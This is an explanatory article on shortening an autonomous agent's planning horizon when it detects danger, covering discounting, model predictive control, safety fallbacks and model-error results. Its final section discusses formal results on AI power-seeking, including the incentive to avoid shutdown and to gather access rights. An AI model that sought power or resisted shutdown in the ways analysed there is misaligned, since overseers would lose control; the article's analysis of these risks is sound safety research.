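# Shortening an Autonomous Agent's Planning Horizon When It Detects Danger: Designs and Safety Consequences

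## What it means to shorten an agent's planning horizon when danger is detected

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Its planning horizon is the number of future steps it considers when choosing an action. Designers usually fix this number in advance, but some agents reduce it when they detect a threat or an anomaly. They then consider only the next few steps until normal planning resumes.

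For example, a delivery robot might be halfway across a side street on a ten-minute route to a customer when a sensor detects something ahead that the robot's software cannot classify. From then on, the robot plans only one second ahead. It may keep moving, even toward the customer, but it chooses its actions without considering anything that would happen more than a second later.

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue their designers' intended goals, call short-sighted agents "myopic". A LessWrong reference entry by Dakara and abramdemski lists reduced instrumental incentives among the properties of such agents. They have fewer reasons to collect resources or influence that would pay off only later, which is one reason to want a shorter horizon. A robot that considers only the next second has no reason to hoard battery charge for tomorrow, but it also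 has no reason to get out of the way of a car that is four seconds away. Whether the change makes the robot safer therefore depends on details that the phrase "shorter horizon" doesn't specify.

### States, rewards and two ways to set a horizon

Control engineers and AI researchers describe such problems using the same few objects, which *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) defines in a common notation. A state describes the situation at one moment. The robot's state is its position, speed and battery charge, and the positions of nearby cars. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a transition model gives the probability of each next state. A reward is a number that scores each step. Control engineers usually minimise costs instead, which is equivalent. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set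 of probabilities over actions, to every state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward under a given policy.

That total needs a limit, which the horizon sets. The simplest kind is a fixed lookahead, which adds up the rewards of the next N steps and ignores the rest. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, the robot's ten-minute plan has 6,000 steps and its one-second plan has 10. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info, uses "myopic" only for an agent that looks a single step ahead. More loosely, the word describes any agent that ignores, or nearly ignores, consequences beyond a few steps.

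The other limit is a discount factor, γ, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step it lies in the future. The agent then maximises

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The weights in this sum add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 2 steps at γ = 0.5. This figure is rough because at γ = 0.99 the first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95%. The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon exactly, as the number of steps after which at most a chosen share ε of the total weight remains. This is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The thesis also treats a fixed lookahead as a discount function whose weights fall to zero after the last step, so both settings are choices of discount function.

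A fixed lookahead and a discount factor treat distant catastrophes differently. A fixed lookahead of nine steps gives a harm at the tenth step no weight, however large the harm is. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the same harm keeps about 1/500 of its weight, so a large enough harm still determines the agent's choice.

Shortening an agent's planning horizon can make it less safe, and shortening it further can make it safer again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, the right branch is worth 4.5 and the agent goes left. At γ = 0.5, an effective horizon of two steps, the right branch is worth 12.5, so the agent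 goes right and incurs the later loss. At γ = 0.1, the right branch is worth 4.5 again and the agent goes left, because the reward of 50 is now discounted to 5, less than the 10 on the left. An agent with a fixed lookahead also goes left at one step, right at two and left at three.

### What stands at the end of the plan

Many robots run receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. The robot estimates its state, plans N steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then measures and plans again. It can therefore revise a one-second plan before the second is up. Lee (2026) says in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the lookahead should be long enough to capture the important consequences of the first action, including, for a moving vehicle, the time it needs to brake.

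A short plan can miss a collision that the robot can no longer avoid. By Lee's figures, a cart moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 m to stop. If the delivery robot has the same brakes and is moving at 3 m/s, 2.1 m from an obstacle, one second of full braking carries it 2.0 m, so a one-second plan contains no collision. But at the end of that second the robot is still moving at 1 m/s and has only 0.1 m in which to stop. Because the planner counts that position as acceptable, it had no reason to brake a moment earlier, when braking would have prevented the collision.

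Planning more often does not solve this problem. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) compares a robot arm planner that predicts how obstacles will move with planners that react only to the obstacles' current positions. Replanning more often helped one of the reactive planners, but its collision rate stayed high even at the highest replanning rate.

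A condition on the last step of the plan does help. A terminal cost, or terminal value, estimates the cost or value of everything after the plan ends. A terminal constraint requires the plan to end in a recovery set, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. For the robot, it might be enough to require every one-second plan to end at a speed from which the robot can stop in the remaining space. That rule rejects the position 2.1 m from the obstacle.

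With a good enough terminal value, the length of the plan hardly matters. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) notes that with the true optimal cost at the end, even a one-step plan yields the same policy as an infinite plan, provided no constraints apply past the end of the plan. In practice, terminal values are approximations, and some lookahead still helps. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares planners of one, five and nine steps in simulation, each with a learned long-term value at the end. The five-step planner earned much more reward than the one-step planner and needed its safety backup much less often. The nine-step planner did no better than the five-step planner in the long run.

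So a one-second plan can be far-sighted if it includes a terminal value. A designer who cuts the number of steps but keeps the terminal value may barely change the agent. The robot would still have its incentive to clear the street, along with any incentive it had to hoard. In an emergency, a terminal value learned on ordinary streets may also be badly wrong about the unusual street that triggered the shorter horizon.

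### The parts of the switch

The trigger is the detector and threshold that determine when the agent changes mode. Some detectors measure how close harm is. In *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026), a monitor estimates the risk of the current plan over a forecast of moving obstacles and triggers replanning when the risk is too high, while a separate filter checks each step. Other detectors measure unfamiliarity. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) presents AESOP, a system for drones and cars that compares each observation with a store of past uneventful ones and gives a high score when it finds nothing similar. A detector can also track model error, the gap between the state the robot predicted one step ago and the state it now measures. Lee recommends watching this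 gap but warns that it may come from a poor model, an unreliable state estimate or bad timing. A person can also trigger the change by pressing a button.

One of these signals can easily occur without the others. A child running towards the robot is close to harm even though the robot is familiar with children. A crumpled plastic sheet may be unfamiliar but harmless, and a wheel slipping on ice produces model error even with nothing in sight.

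A trigger can fire when there is no danger (a false alarm) or fail to fire when there is (a missed alarm), and moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. AESOP sets the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary observations scores below it, and its detector runs 20 times a second, or 12,000 times in a ten-minute trip. Even if 99.9% of ordinary observations score below the threshold, about 12 per trip will cross it, though neighbouring frames look alike and would often count as one alarm. At that rate, the fallback mode, meaning whatever the agent does after the trigger fires, becomes part of daily operation and has to be tolerable when nothing is wrong.

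An agent can have several planning horizons at once, and a switch could shorten only some of them. In the example from artint.info, the module that keeps a delivery robot upright runs indefinitely, while the plan for one coffee delivery ends at the door. A switch could shorten the delivery plan and leave the balance module alone. The rule for setting the new length also varies. *Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Ground Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes horizons that depend on speed, tracking error or distance to obstacles. Its simplest case uses a short horizon above some speed and a long one below it. That rule shortens the lookahead when the vehicle needs the most room to stop, so something else has to cover the distance beyond the horizon. Not every variable horizon responds to danger. The method in *Adaptive Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2016) shortens the lookahead as the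 system settles down, to save computation.

The agent also needs a rule for returning to normal planning. In AESOP, a flagged observation triggers a slower language model that judges whether the anomaly matters. While the model runs, the controller keeps a plan for continuing the task feasible, along with others for reaching a safe region. If the anomaly is judged harmless, the robot continues its task. A simpler rule resumes normal planning once the score drops back below the threshold, but the agent will switch repeatedly between modes if the score hovers there.

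### Four designs, one side street

Finally, a design must specify which goal the agent keeps after it switches to a shorter horizon. Four designs make different choices here, and the robot in the street would behave differently under each.

The robot might simply brake and stand in the side street until something or someone releases it. This is easy to build and to predict, but artint.info calls it error-prone because a robot has momentum and people behind it may run into it. Where the robot stands also matters. A Coco delivery robot in Miami sat on rail tracks for at least 15 minutes before a train destroyed it, according to NDTV's *Food Delivery Robot Stuck On Tracks Demolished By Train In Miami*. The incident record, OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), attributes the halt to a hardware failure and lists no injuries. The case shows that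 a stationary robot can be in great danger, but it is little evidence of how well stopping rules work, because no such rule put the robot there. For automated road vehicles, engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot continue its trip.

If the goal stays the same and only the horizon shortens, the robot still scores itself on progress towards the customer, but only over the next second. It edges around the unknown shape if that second looks clear. It doesn't return to the kerb to avoid a car four seconds away, because returning would lose progress and the car is beyond its horizon. This is the purest form of the switch, and the one where the hope about hoarding and the worry about the car both fully apply.

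With a separate safety goal, the robot stops planning for the delivery and tries only to reach the kerb. It follows a recovery policy, a controller whose sole aim is to bring the system back to safe states. An early version, *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (2017), models its responses on how prey animals react to predators. The horizon need not shrink, because the robot may need to plan the full five seconds ahead to reach the kerb. The safety goal must also be reachable from wherever the alarm goes off. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) considers a delivery drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable. A drone that lands on the spot may come down in trees or on a road, so the controller restricts normal flight so that a safe landing area is always within reach.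 The more perception error the controller tolerates before it sounds the alarm, the more conservatively the drone must fly during normal flight.

The last design shortens the task plan but keeps long-range safety constraints. The robot plans its delivery one second at a time, but it may take a step only if it could still leave the street afterward, before traffic arrives. It might inch around the shape, or turn back if the gap could trap it. This design seems the most attractive of the four in principle, but it relies on a sound prediction of what could go wrong, and that prediction is weak when the robot cannot classify an object.

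### Caution, slowness and risk aversion

Shortening a robot's planning horizon does not by itself make the robot move slowly or avoid risks.

Caution often means gathering information before acting, and the benefit of that information comes later. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that places extra value on information with one that plans for reward alone, in a simulated task of choosing among uncertain options. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 22 percentage points higher. The heavier discounting at γ = 0.9 removed this advantage, and both agents behaved identically, making about two observations before acting.

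An agent can also slow down without changing its horizon. In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) drove a full-sized off-road vehicle over about 3.3 km of mixed ground, planning with a fixed horizon. The vehicle sped up in open fields and slowed between a tree and a ditch, where the predicted spread of its motion would fit through the gap only at low speed.

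Risk aversion means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would. It also has its own setting. Gibson and colleagues, for example, could make the vehicle drive faster by halving the setting that scales its predicted uncertainty. The navigation planner in *RCSP* (2026) is both risk-averse and short-sighted, because it samples short futures and scores each action by the worst of them. In contrast, the robot that keeps its delivery goal but counts only the next second may be fast, bold and indifferent to risk.

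### Where the evidence comes from

No single research field studies this switch, and the evidence is of several kinds. Proofs establish what must happen if certain assumptions hold, but not whether a given robot meets them. Trials with robots and learned policies test real mechanisms, though only under the conditions of the trial. Laboratory studies show how people and animals change their planning under threat, which can suggest a mechanism for a machine without showing that it would work there. Experiments with language-model agents can test whether training for short horizons changes behaviour, usually in invented tasks. Fleet records show how often robotaxis stop and what happens next, but mostly include little about the causes. A close investigation of one crash can identify its causes, though not how common they are.

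## Mathematical results: when danger or model error favours a shorter horizon

Two mathematical arguments support planning less far ahead in danger. The first is that a reward 50 steps away should count for little if the agent will probably have stopped operating by then. The second is that if the agent's model of the world is poor, a long plan may be based on the model's mistakes. Both arguments are correct under their assumptions, but emergencies often violate those assumptions because the agent could often do something about the danger.

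### Danger as a discount

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per step that the agent's operation ends permanently. If h is constant, the agent is still running after t steps with probability (1 − h)ᵗ. Discounting already weights a reward at that step by γᵗ, so its full weight is (γ(1 − h))ᵗ, and 1 − h acts as a second discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a hazard rate of h = 0.1 lowers the combined factor to 0.891 and the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 9.

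*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) shows that the equivalence is exact. Every policy has the same value in every state whether the agent discounts by γ or doesn't discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. A designer can therefore either put a known, constant hazard into the agent's model or shorten the horizon by the matching amount, and the agent will behave the same way. Doing both counts the danger twice, which in the example above would cut the effective horizon to about 5 steps.

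An alarm rarely gives an exact hazard rate, and uncertainty about the rate changes the shape of the right discount curve. Fedus and colleagues build on a 1998 result by Sozou and consider a hazard that is constant during an episode but unknown to the agent. If the possible values follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving t steps is 1/(1 + kt). This "hyperbolic" curve falls quickly at first and then slowly, because an agent that has survived a long time is probably in one of the safer environments. With a mean hazard of 0.1, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 17% of its weight, compared with less than 1% if the agent knew the rate was 0.1. So simply lowering γ after an uncertain alarm discounts the distant future too heavily.

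In a small simulation, an agent chooses among paths, where path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. Each episode has its own hidden hazard. Hyperbolic discounting estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor. With a well-tuned single factor of 0.975, the agent still picked the best path, but that factor would have been a poor basis for choosing among the others if the best path had been closed.

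In all these calculations, the only penalty for the agent's end is the loss of the rewards it would have earned afterwards. If the delivery robot's trip ends in a collision with a cyclist, the harm to the cyclist is counted only through a separate negative reward. A shorter horizon also reduces the weight of that negative reward if the collision is several steps away.

### A danger the agent can remove

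In Fedus and colleagues' setting, the hazard is fixed at the start of each episode and the agent cannot change it. The conclusion is very different when the agent can remove the danger.

Suppose the delivery robot has a loose wheel, which gives it a 0.1 chance per step of breaking down for good. If it drives on, it earns 1 per step for as long as it lasts. It can instead spend one step tightening the wheel. It earns nothing during that step and still faces the old hazard, but afterwards the hazard is zero and it earns 1 per step indefinitely. The two choices are worth

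driving on: 1/(1 − 0.9γ)

repairing: 0.9γ/(1 − γ)

| γ | Effective horizon without hazard | Driving on | Repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 9.2 | 89.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 5.3 | 8.1 |
| 0.8 | 5 steps | 3.57 | 3.60 |
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Repairing the wheel is the better choice only if γ is above about 0.80. With a fixed lookahead and no discounting, the robot repairs the wheel only if it looks at least seven steps ahead. Slower repairs require a longer horizon. If tightening the wheel took five steps, γ would have to be above about 0.93, an effective horizon of 15 steps. A robot whose horizon shrinks to two steps when it detects the loose wheel will drive on until the wheel comes off.

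The robot can make the same mistake without any switch if its designer represents the hazard as a discount. Suppose the designer deletes the hazard from the robot's model and lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.891 to compensate. The robot still correctly values driving on at 9.2, but it now values repairing at 8.2, when the real value is 89.1. The danger is now part of the robot's preferences, which repairing can't change, so repairing appears to lose one step's reward and achieve nothing.

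Part of this difference is captured by action variation, which *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses to measure how much an agent's choice of action can change what happens next. For any two actions in the same state, the absolute differences between their next-state probabilities are summed, and the action variation is the largest such sum in the problem. It ranges from 0 to 2. At 0, the agent's actions have no effect on later states, so a myopic agent with γ = 0 loses nothing. In the loose-wheel example it is 1.8, because driving on leads to a loose wheel with probability 0.9 and repairing leads to a sound one with the same probability.

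The survival argument therefore applies to dangers the agent cannot affect. In a hailstorm that the robot can neither escape nor shorten, a nine-step horizon may be appropriate. If there is a shelter nearby, the model should represent the hazard as something the robot's actions can change.

### Stochastic decision horizons

Heavier discounting in danger can also make an agent more far-sighted about danger, if the agent takes the discounting into account in advance. That is the idea behind a training method from Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the environment reports a violation c, which is zero if the agent is within its limits and grows as it exceeds them. The method turns c into a continuation probability,

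α = exp(−λc),

where λ sets how severely violations count. It then replaces the reward r with αr and the discount factor γ with γα. With λ = 0.2 and a violation of 1, α is about 0.82, so the agent loses 18% of that step's reward and 18% of the value of everything that follows. The simulation itself carries on. Only the training objective treats the violation as a possible death.

The penalty can be large. An agent that earns a reward of 1 per step at γ = 0.99 has a discounted return of 100, and one violation of this size reduces it to about 82. The agent would accept a detour of up to 19 steps without reward to avoid the violation.

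Milosevic and colleagues prove that the transformed objective corresponds to a constrained problem. In this problem, the episode is judged at a random step, with step t chosen with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. The agent must maximise its reward at that step, counting only runs that have "survived" until then, while keeping its probability of surviving at or above some level ρ. For a fixed strength of the constraint, enforcing it amounts to adding a constant η to the reward for every step the agent survives. The constraint applies to an average over time, with early steps weighted most, so it does not guarantee that any particular step will be safe.

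Shortening the horizon after a violation penalises an agent only if it expects positive future rewards. If it expects to lose 1 at every step, its future is worth −100, and a violation that shortens the horizon could raise that value to −82. The theory therefore assumes that rewards are never negative. For benchmark tasks with negative rewards, Milosevic and colleagues add a positive constant to the rewards.

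The researchers tested the method on three simulated humanoids that had to learn to walk, the most complex of which had 90 muscles. Violations included excessive joint torque and a ground force above 1.3 times body weight. They compared the method with Effort Weight Adaptation (EWA), an earlier method that keeps adjusting the penalty on muscular effort during training. On the 90-muscle body, the new method's best match with human walking was 62.9% after 21 million training steps, compared with 64.6% after 90 million for EWA. On the two simpler bodies, the methods' best scores were within a percentage point of each other. Each result averages three training runs, and the researchers describe the match score as a coarse indicator. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a difficult skill under this kind of discounting, but it tested limits on gait and included no emergencies.

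Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, was a harder test because it limits the total amount of violation, which the method does not track. The method's objective can favour a policy with severe violations in some runs over one with small violations in every run. For example, with λ = 0.2, a policy that accumulates 5 units of violation in every run has a survival score of exp(−1), or 0.37. A policy with no violations in half its runs and 1,000 units in the other half scores 0.50, although its average violation is 100 times as high.

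Across eight tasks, both algorithms that Milosevic and colleagues built on this objective had far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and earned competitive rewards. With a fixed λ, however, one of them either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward on the CarButton task. On PointGoal, neither met the cost limit of 25 after a million steps. One met it after three million, with an average cost of 23.3, but the spread was 11.4, so some runs probably still exceeded it.

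The method discourages dangerous actions but does not prohibit them. If an agent must never take certain actions, Milosevic and colleagues recommend adding or substituting a method that blocks unsafe actions, such as a controller that keeps the agent within a recovery set.

### Two meanings of "discount more in danger"

The humanoids learned to avoid violations because the extra discounting was part of the objective for the whole trajectory. A switch that lowers γ when the agent enters danger is a different design, even if it uses the same values of γ.

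In the loose-wheel example, suppose γ is 0.5 while the wheel is loose and 0.99 otherwise. If this rule is part of the objective, the robot's calculation takes into account that γ will rise again after the repair. A repaired robot has a future worth 100, so repairing is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. Driving on is worth 1.8, so the robot repairs the wheel at once. If the rule is instead a setting that changes when the alarm goes off, the robot evaluates its entire future at γ = 0.5. Repairing is then worth 0.9 and driving on is still worth 1.8, so the robot drives on.

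The two designs also differ before the wheel comes loose. If the rule is part of the robot's objective, the robot has an added reason to avoid potholes, because a loose wheel would reduce the value of everything that follows. If the rule is a setting, a robot planning at γ = 0.99 has no reason to avoid potholes beyond the hazard itself, and its plan does not account for the later switch to a shorter horizon.

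Unlike the rule in this example, stochastic decision horizons multiply the current reward, as well as future rewards, by α. If a violation depends only on the agent's current state, α scales the value of every available action equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, so the agent is no more short-sighted during the violation than before it. The results for this method are therefore evidence about training an agent to stay out of danger, but they provide little support for making an agent myopic once danger has begun.

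### Planning with a poor model

In the argument from model error, the discount factor is a planning setting from the outset. The agent's goal stays long-term, and it plans over a shorter horizon only because its predictions are unreliable. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) compares the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample.

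Their agent knows the rewards but has to estimate from data where each action leads. At γ = 0, these estimates do not matter because the agent takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward, so only one policy can be optimal (barring ties). As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible set of transitions, so errors in the estimates can lead the planner to more bad policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that no policy leaves this set as γ rises, and that for γ close enough to 1 the set contains a large share of all policies, such as at least 256 of the 1,024 possible with ten states and two actions.

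Their main theorem limits the planning loss, which is the value the agent gives up by following the policy it computed instead of the best one. Both policies are judged in the real environment, at the discount factor β that defines the true goal. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ M(β − γ)/((1 − β)(1 − γ)) + (2M/(1 − γ)²) · √(ln(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n))

Here M is the largest reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of candidate policies at γ, and n is the number of observations of each action in each state.

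The first term is the loss from short-sighted planning, and it falls to zero as γ approaches β. The second term is the loss from an inaccurate model, and it grows quickly with γ. Its leading factor, 2/(1 − γ)², is 8 at γ = 0.5, 200 at γ = 0.9 and 20,000 at γ = 0.99. More data shrink the second term but not the first, so the best planning horizon lengthens as the agent learns.

To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states, two actions and β = 0.99. The agent learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions and planned with discount factors γ from 0 to 0.99. The loss typically fell and then rose as γ increased. The best γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, rising with the amount of data, so an agent with a true horizon of 100 steps did best by planning only two or three steps ahead.

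The theorem explains the direction of this effect much better than its size. At β = 0.99 and M = 1, no policy can earn more than 100, but the bound's first term alone is 98 at γ = 0.5. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bound for the same kind of random problem. With fewer than 50,000 observations per action and state, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, and with more than 900,000 it is lowest at the full horizon. But when they repeated the experiment, they found the U-shape with only 5 to 50 sequences of data.

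Mistakes also matter less in random problems. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, each action could lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a mistake soon faded. Lefebvre and Durand measured the effect of short-sightedness alone, with a perfect model, in 10,000 similar problems. Even a fully myopic agent lost only a few per cent of the achievable value on average. On a street, a mistake can have more lasting effects, such as damage to a robot that is hit by a car.

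A designer can address model error without shortening the horizon, and so without making the agent indifferent to distant harm. Arumugam and colleagues kept the horizon long and had the agent plan as if a fixed share of its own actions would be random. Such a plan cannot depend on a precise sequence of moves that works only in the flawed model. As with γ, an intermediate value worked best, but the best amount of randomness fell as the data grew, whereas the best γ rose. Restricting the agent to simpler policies also reduced overfitting.

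Limited computing time, like limited data, can favour a shorter horizon. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner that had an accurate model but could only sample possible futures from it. In a simulated task of exploring a map and collecting rocks, an intermediate planning depth earned the most reward, and the best depth grew as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So if an emergency leaves the agent little time to compute, a shallower search may give a better plan, and a terminal value can still account for what happens beyond the search depth.

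### Setting the horizon state by state

A model is rarely wrong everywhere, which suggests shortening the horizon only in states where it is wrong. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called AdaMVE. The agent learns the value of states from experience and uses its model to speed up the learning. It simulates a few steps, adds up the rewards and adds its current value estimate for the state where the simulation ends. The agent also learns how much model error accumulates over simulations of different lengths from each state. It then averages the estimates from the different lengths, giving exponentially less weight to lengths with more error.

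In one test, an agent using AdaMVE had to find a goal in a maze of four rooms. Its model was perfect in three rooms and completely random in the fourth. The agent learned to use a horizon of zero in the fourth room and longer horizons elsewhere. It learned the task faster than an agent without a model, while a version with a fixed horizon failed to learn it.

In the fourth room, where its horizon was zero, this agent stopped simulating but still accounted for the long-term future, because it relied on value estimates learned from real visits. An agent that meets a new kind of emergency has no such visits to learn from, and its estimates of model error may be as poor as its value estimates. Even in the familiar settings that Xiao and colleagues studied, plain AdaMVE was no better than the baselines while the agent was still learning its model, because the error estimates could not keep up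 with the changing model. It beat them only after the researchers trained the model on the half of the data with the smallest estimated errors.

An agent can also learn its discount factor directly, but the obvious training objective, minimising the errors in the agent's own value predictions, fails. A lower discount factor makes those predictions depend less on the future, so the errors shrink even if the agent has learned nothing about which states need a short horizon. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to choose a discount factor between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. A version trained with this objective ended up with an average discount factor of 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments reported. On a simulated humanoid, it scored 616, compared with 5,371 for a fixed discount factor.

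Any agent that adjusts its own horizon to reduce its prediction errors faces the same problem. Wang and colleagues avoided it by comparing the agent's one-step estimates with multi-step returns calculated using a separate discount factor. On a navigation task with hazards, their agent had an average safety cost of 29.4, compared with 52.5 with a fixed discount factor, and earned slightly more reward. The spreads were 18.6 and 40.8, so the difference in cost is uncertain.

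### When the agent cannot see clearly

Danger often comes with poor information, as when there is fog or a sensor is failing. Lefebvre and Durand studied this case by merging the ten states of their random problems into fewer and fewer distinguishable observations. For each problem, they found the discount factor above which the best policy stops changing. This threshold tended to fall as the agent could tell fewer states apart. When all ten states looked the same, a myopic agent did as well as any other.

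They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With perfect sensors, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate noise, a shorter horizon could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task at any horizon.

A shorter horizon does less harm in these problems because an agent that cannot tell its states apart has less control over where it goes next, and so gains less from planning. The agents in the random problems also had no memory and acted only on their latest observation, so they could not stop, look around and use what they had learned, which is an important response to poor information. The benefit of gathering information comes later, so heavy discounting can remove it, as the first section described.

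In Lefebvre and Durand's bounds, the potential loss from a short horizon also grows with the action variation and with the difference in value between the best and worst states. Both are large in an emergency that the agent can still escape, because the robot's next move may decide whether a car hits it, and the two outcomes differ enormously in value. The stakes therefore strengthen the case for a long horizon even as poor predictions favour a short one, and the mathematics does not establish which effect is larger in a given street.

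### Shorter can be worse, and shorter still can be better

Suppose a designer has weighed these effects and decided to shorten the horizon. A moderate cut may look like a safe compromise, but it can be worse than either extreme, as in the first section's example from Samiei and colleagues (10 now on the left, or 0, 50 and −50 on the right). The agent takes the right branch, which earns nothing in total, when

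50γ − 50γ² > 10,

which holds for γ between about 0.28 and 0.72, or effective horizons of roughly 1.4 to 3.6 steps.

The delivery robot could face such a choice on the side street. Waiting at the kerb brings a small benefit now, while darting through a gap brings nothing at first, then a large gain in progress, then a collision. A robot that behaves well at its normal horizon and at a horizon of one step may still dart through the gap at a horizon of two or three.

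The number of such reversals depends on how often the difference between two options' rewards changes sign over time. Subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right branch's at each step gives −10, 50, −50. The sign changes twice, so by Descartes' rule of signs the preference can flip at no more than two values of γ. In another of Samiei and colleagues' examples, the right branch's only reward is 200 after four steps, so the sign changes once and there is one threshold, at γ of about 0.47. The repair example also has one threshold, because repairing earns less reward than driving on at first and never less afterwards.

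A real emergency can involve a series of gains and losses, and therefore many thresholds. If the agent lowers γ gradually as its estimate of the danger rises, tests at only the normal and emergency horizons miss the values in between. Learning the right horizon for each state is not yet a reliable alternative. Samiei and colleagues trained an agent to combine ten discount factors, with weights that depended on the state, in three simulated tasks. In the third task, every run collected the main reward, but five runs gave more weight to discount factors poorly suited to the task.

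## Mathematical results: power-seeking and irreversible actions under short horizons

So far, we have judged short horizons by how much reward the agent loses. Another reason to want a short horizon is that a short-sighted agent should be less inclined to gather power, meaning anything that helps with many different goals, such as money, computing capacity, access rights or staying switched on.

The argument is that power is useful later and a short-sighted agent gives later events little weight, so the agent will not give up anything now to gain power.

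The second premise is true by definition, but the first holds only for some kinds of power, because other kinds are useful immediately. The conclusion also applies only to power that the agent must give something up to get. If a software agent is given an administrator's password as part of its task, a short horizon gives it no reason to refuse.

An irreversible action permanently prevents the agent or others from reaching some states, and the loss often comes long after the gain. A shorter horizon therefore weakens the agent's incentive to avoid such actions, as well as its incentive to hoard resources.

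### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They imagine drawing the agent's reward function R at random, and they ask how well the agent could do on average from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the value of the best policy for that reward function, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, so power stays finite as γ approaches 1. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

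In the main example, an agent is at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that the agent can never leave. The other two lead to a left room and a right room, each with two states. The agent can stay in only one of the states in the left room, but in either state in the right room. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.

The shutdown state has a power of 1/2 at every γ, the average of a single random reward. A state in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two. In the left-hand room, the state where the agent can stay has a power of

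(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ),

which is 0.67 at γ = 0, 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 as γ approaches 1. The two rooms are therefore tied at γ = 0, because each offers two options for the next step and no later step counts. The drawback of the left-hand room is that an agent that prefers the other state can be there only every second step, and this matters only to an agent that looks further ahead.

Even at γ = 0, both rooms have more power than the shutdown state. Turner (2022) proves in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that at γ = 0 any state's power is the average of the best reward the agent could expect on the next step. States can therefore still differ in power under full myopia, but their power depends only on the next step. A fully myopic agent does not seek this power, however. At the junction, it goes to whichever neighbouring state has the highest reward, regardless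 of the options it would have there. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to go left as right.

### How much of the tendency survives at low γ

The main result of Turner and colleagues concerns an agent choosing between a richer and a poorer branch. It assumes that the richer branch contains a copy of the poorer one, so that with some states relabelled, the agent could do everything on the richer branch that it could do on the poorer one. It also assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the states on either branch. Under these conditions, for any reward function, among all the versions made by shuffling which states get which rewards, at least as many make the richer branch optimal as make the poorer one optimal.

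The theorem holds for every γ from 0 to 1, so it alone gives no reason to think that an agent at γ = 0.5 seeks less power than one at γ = 0.99. It establishes which branch most reward functions favour, but not how large that majority is. The size of the majority does depend on γ, and an example in Turner's thesis shows how.

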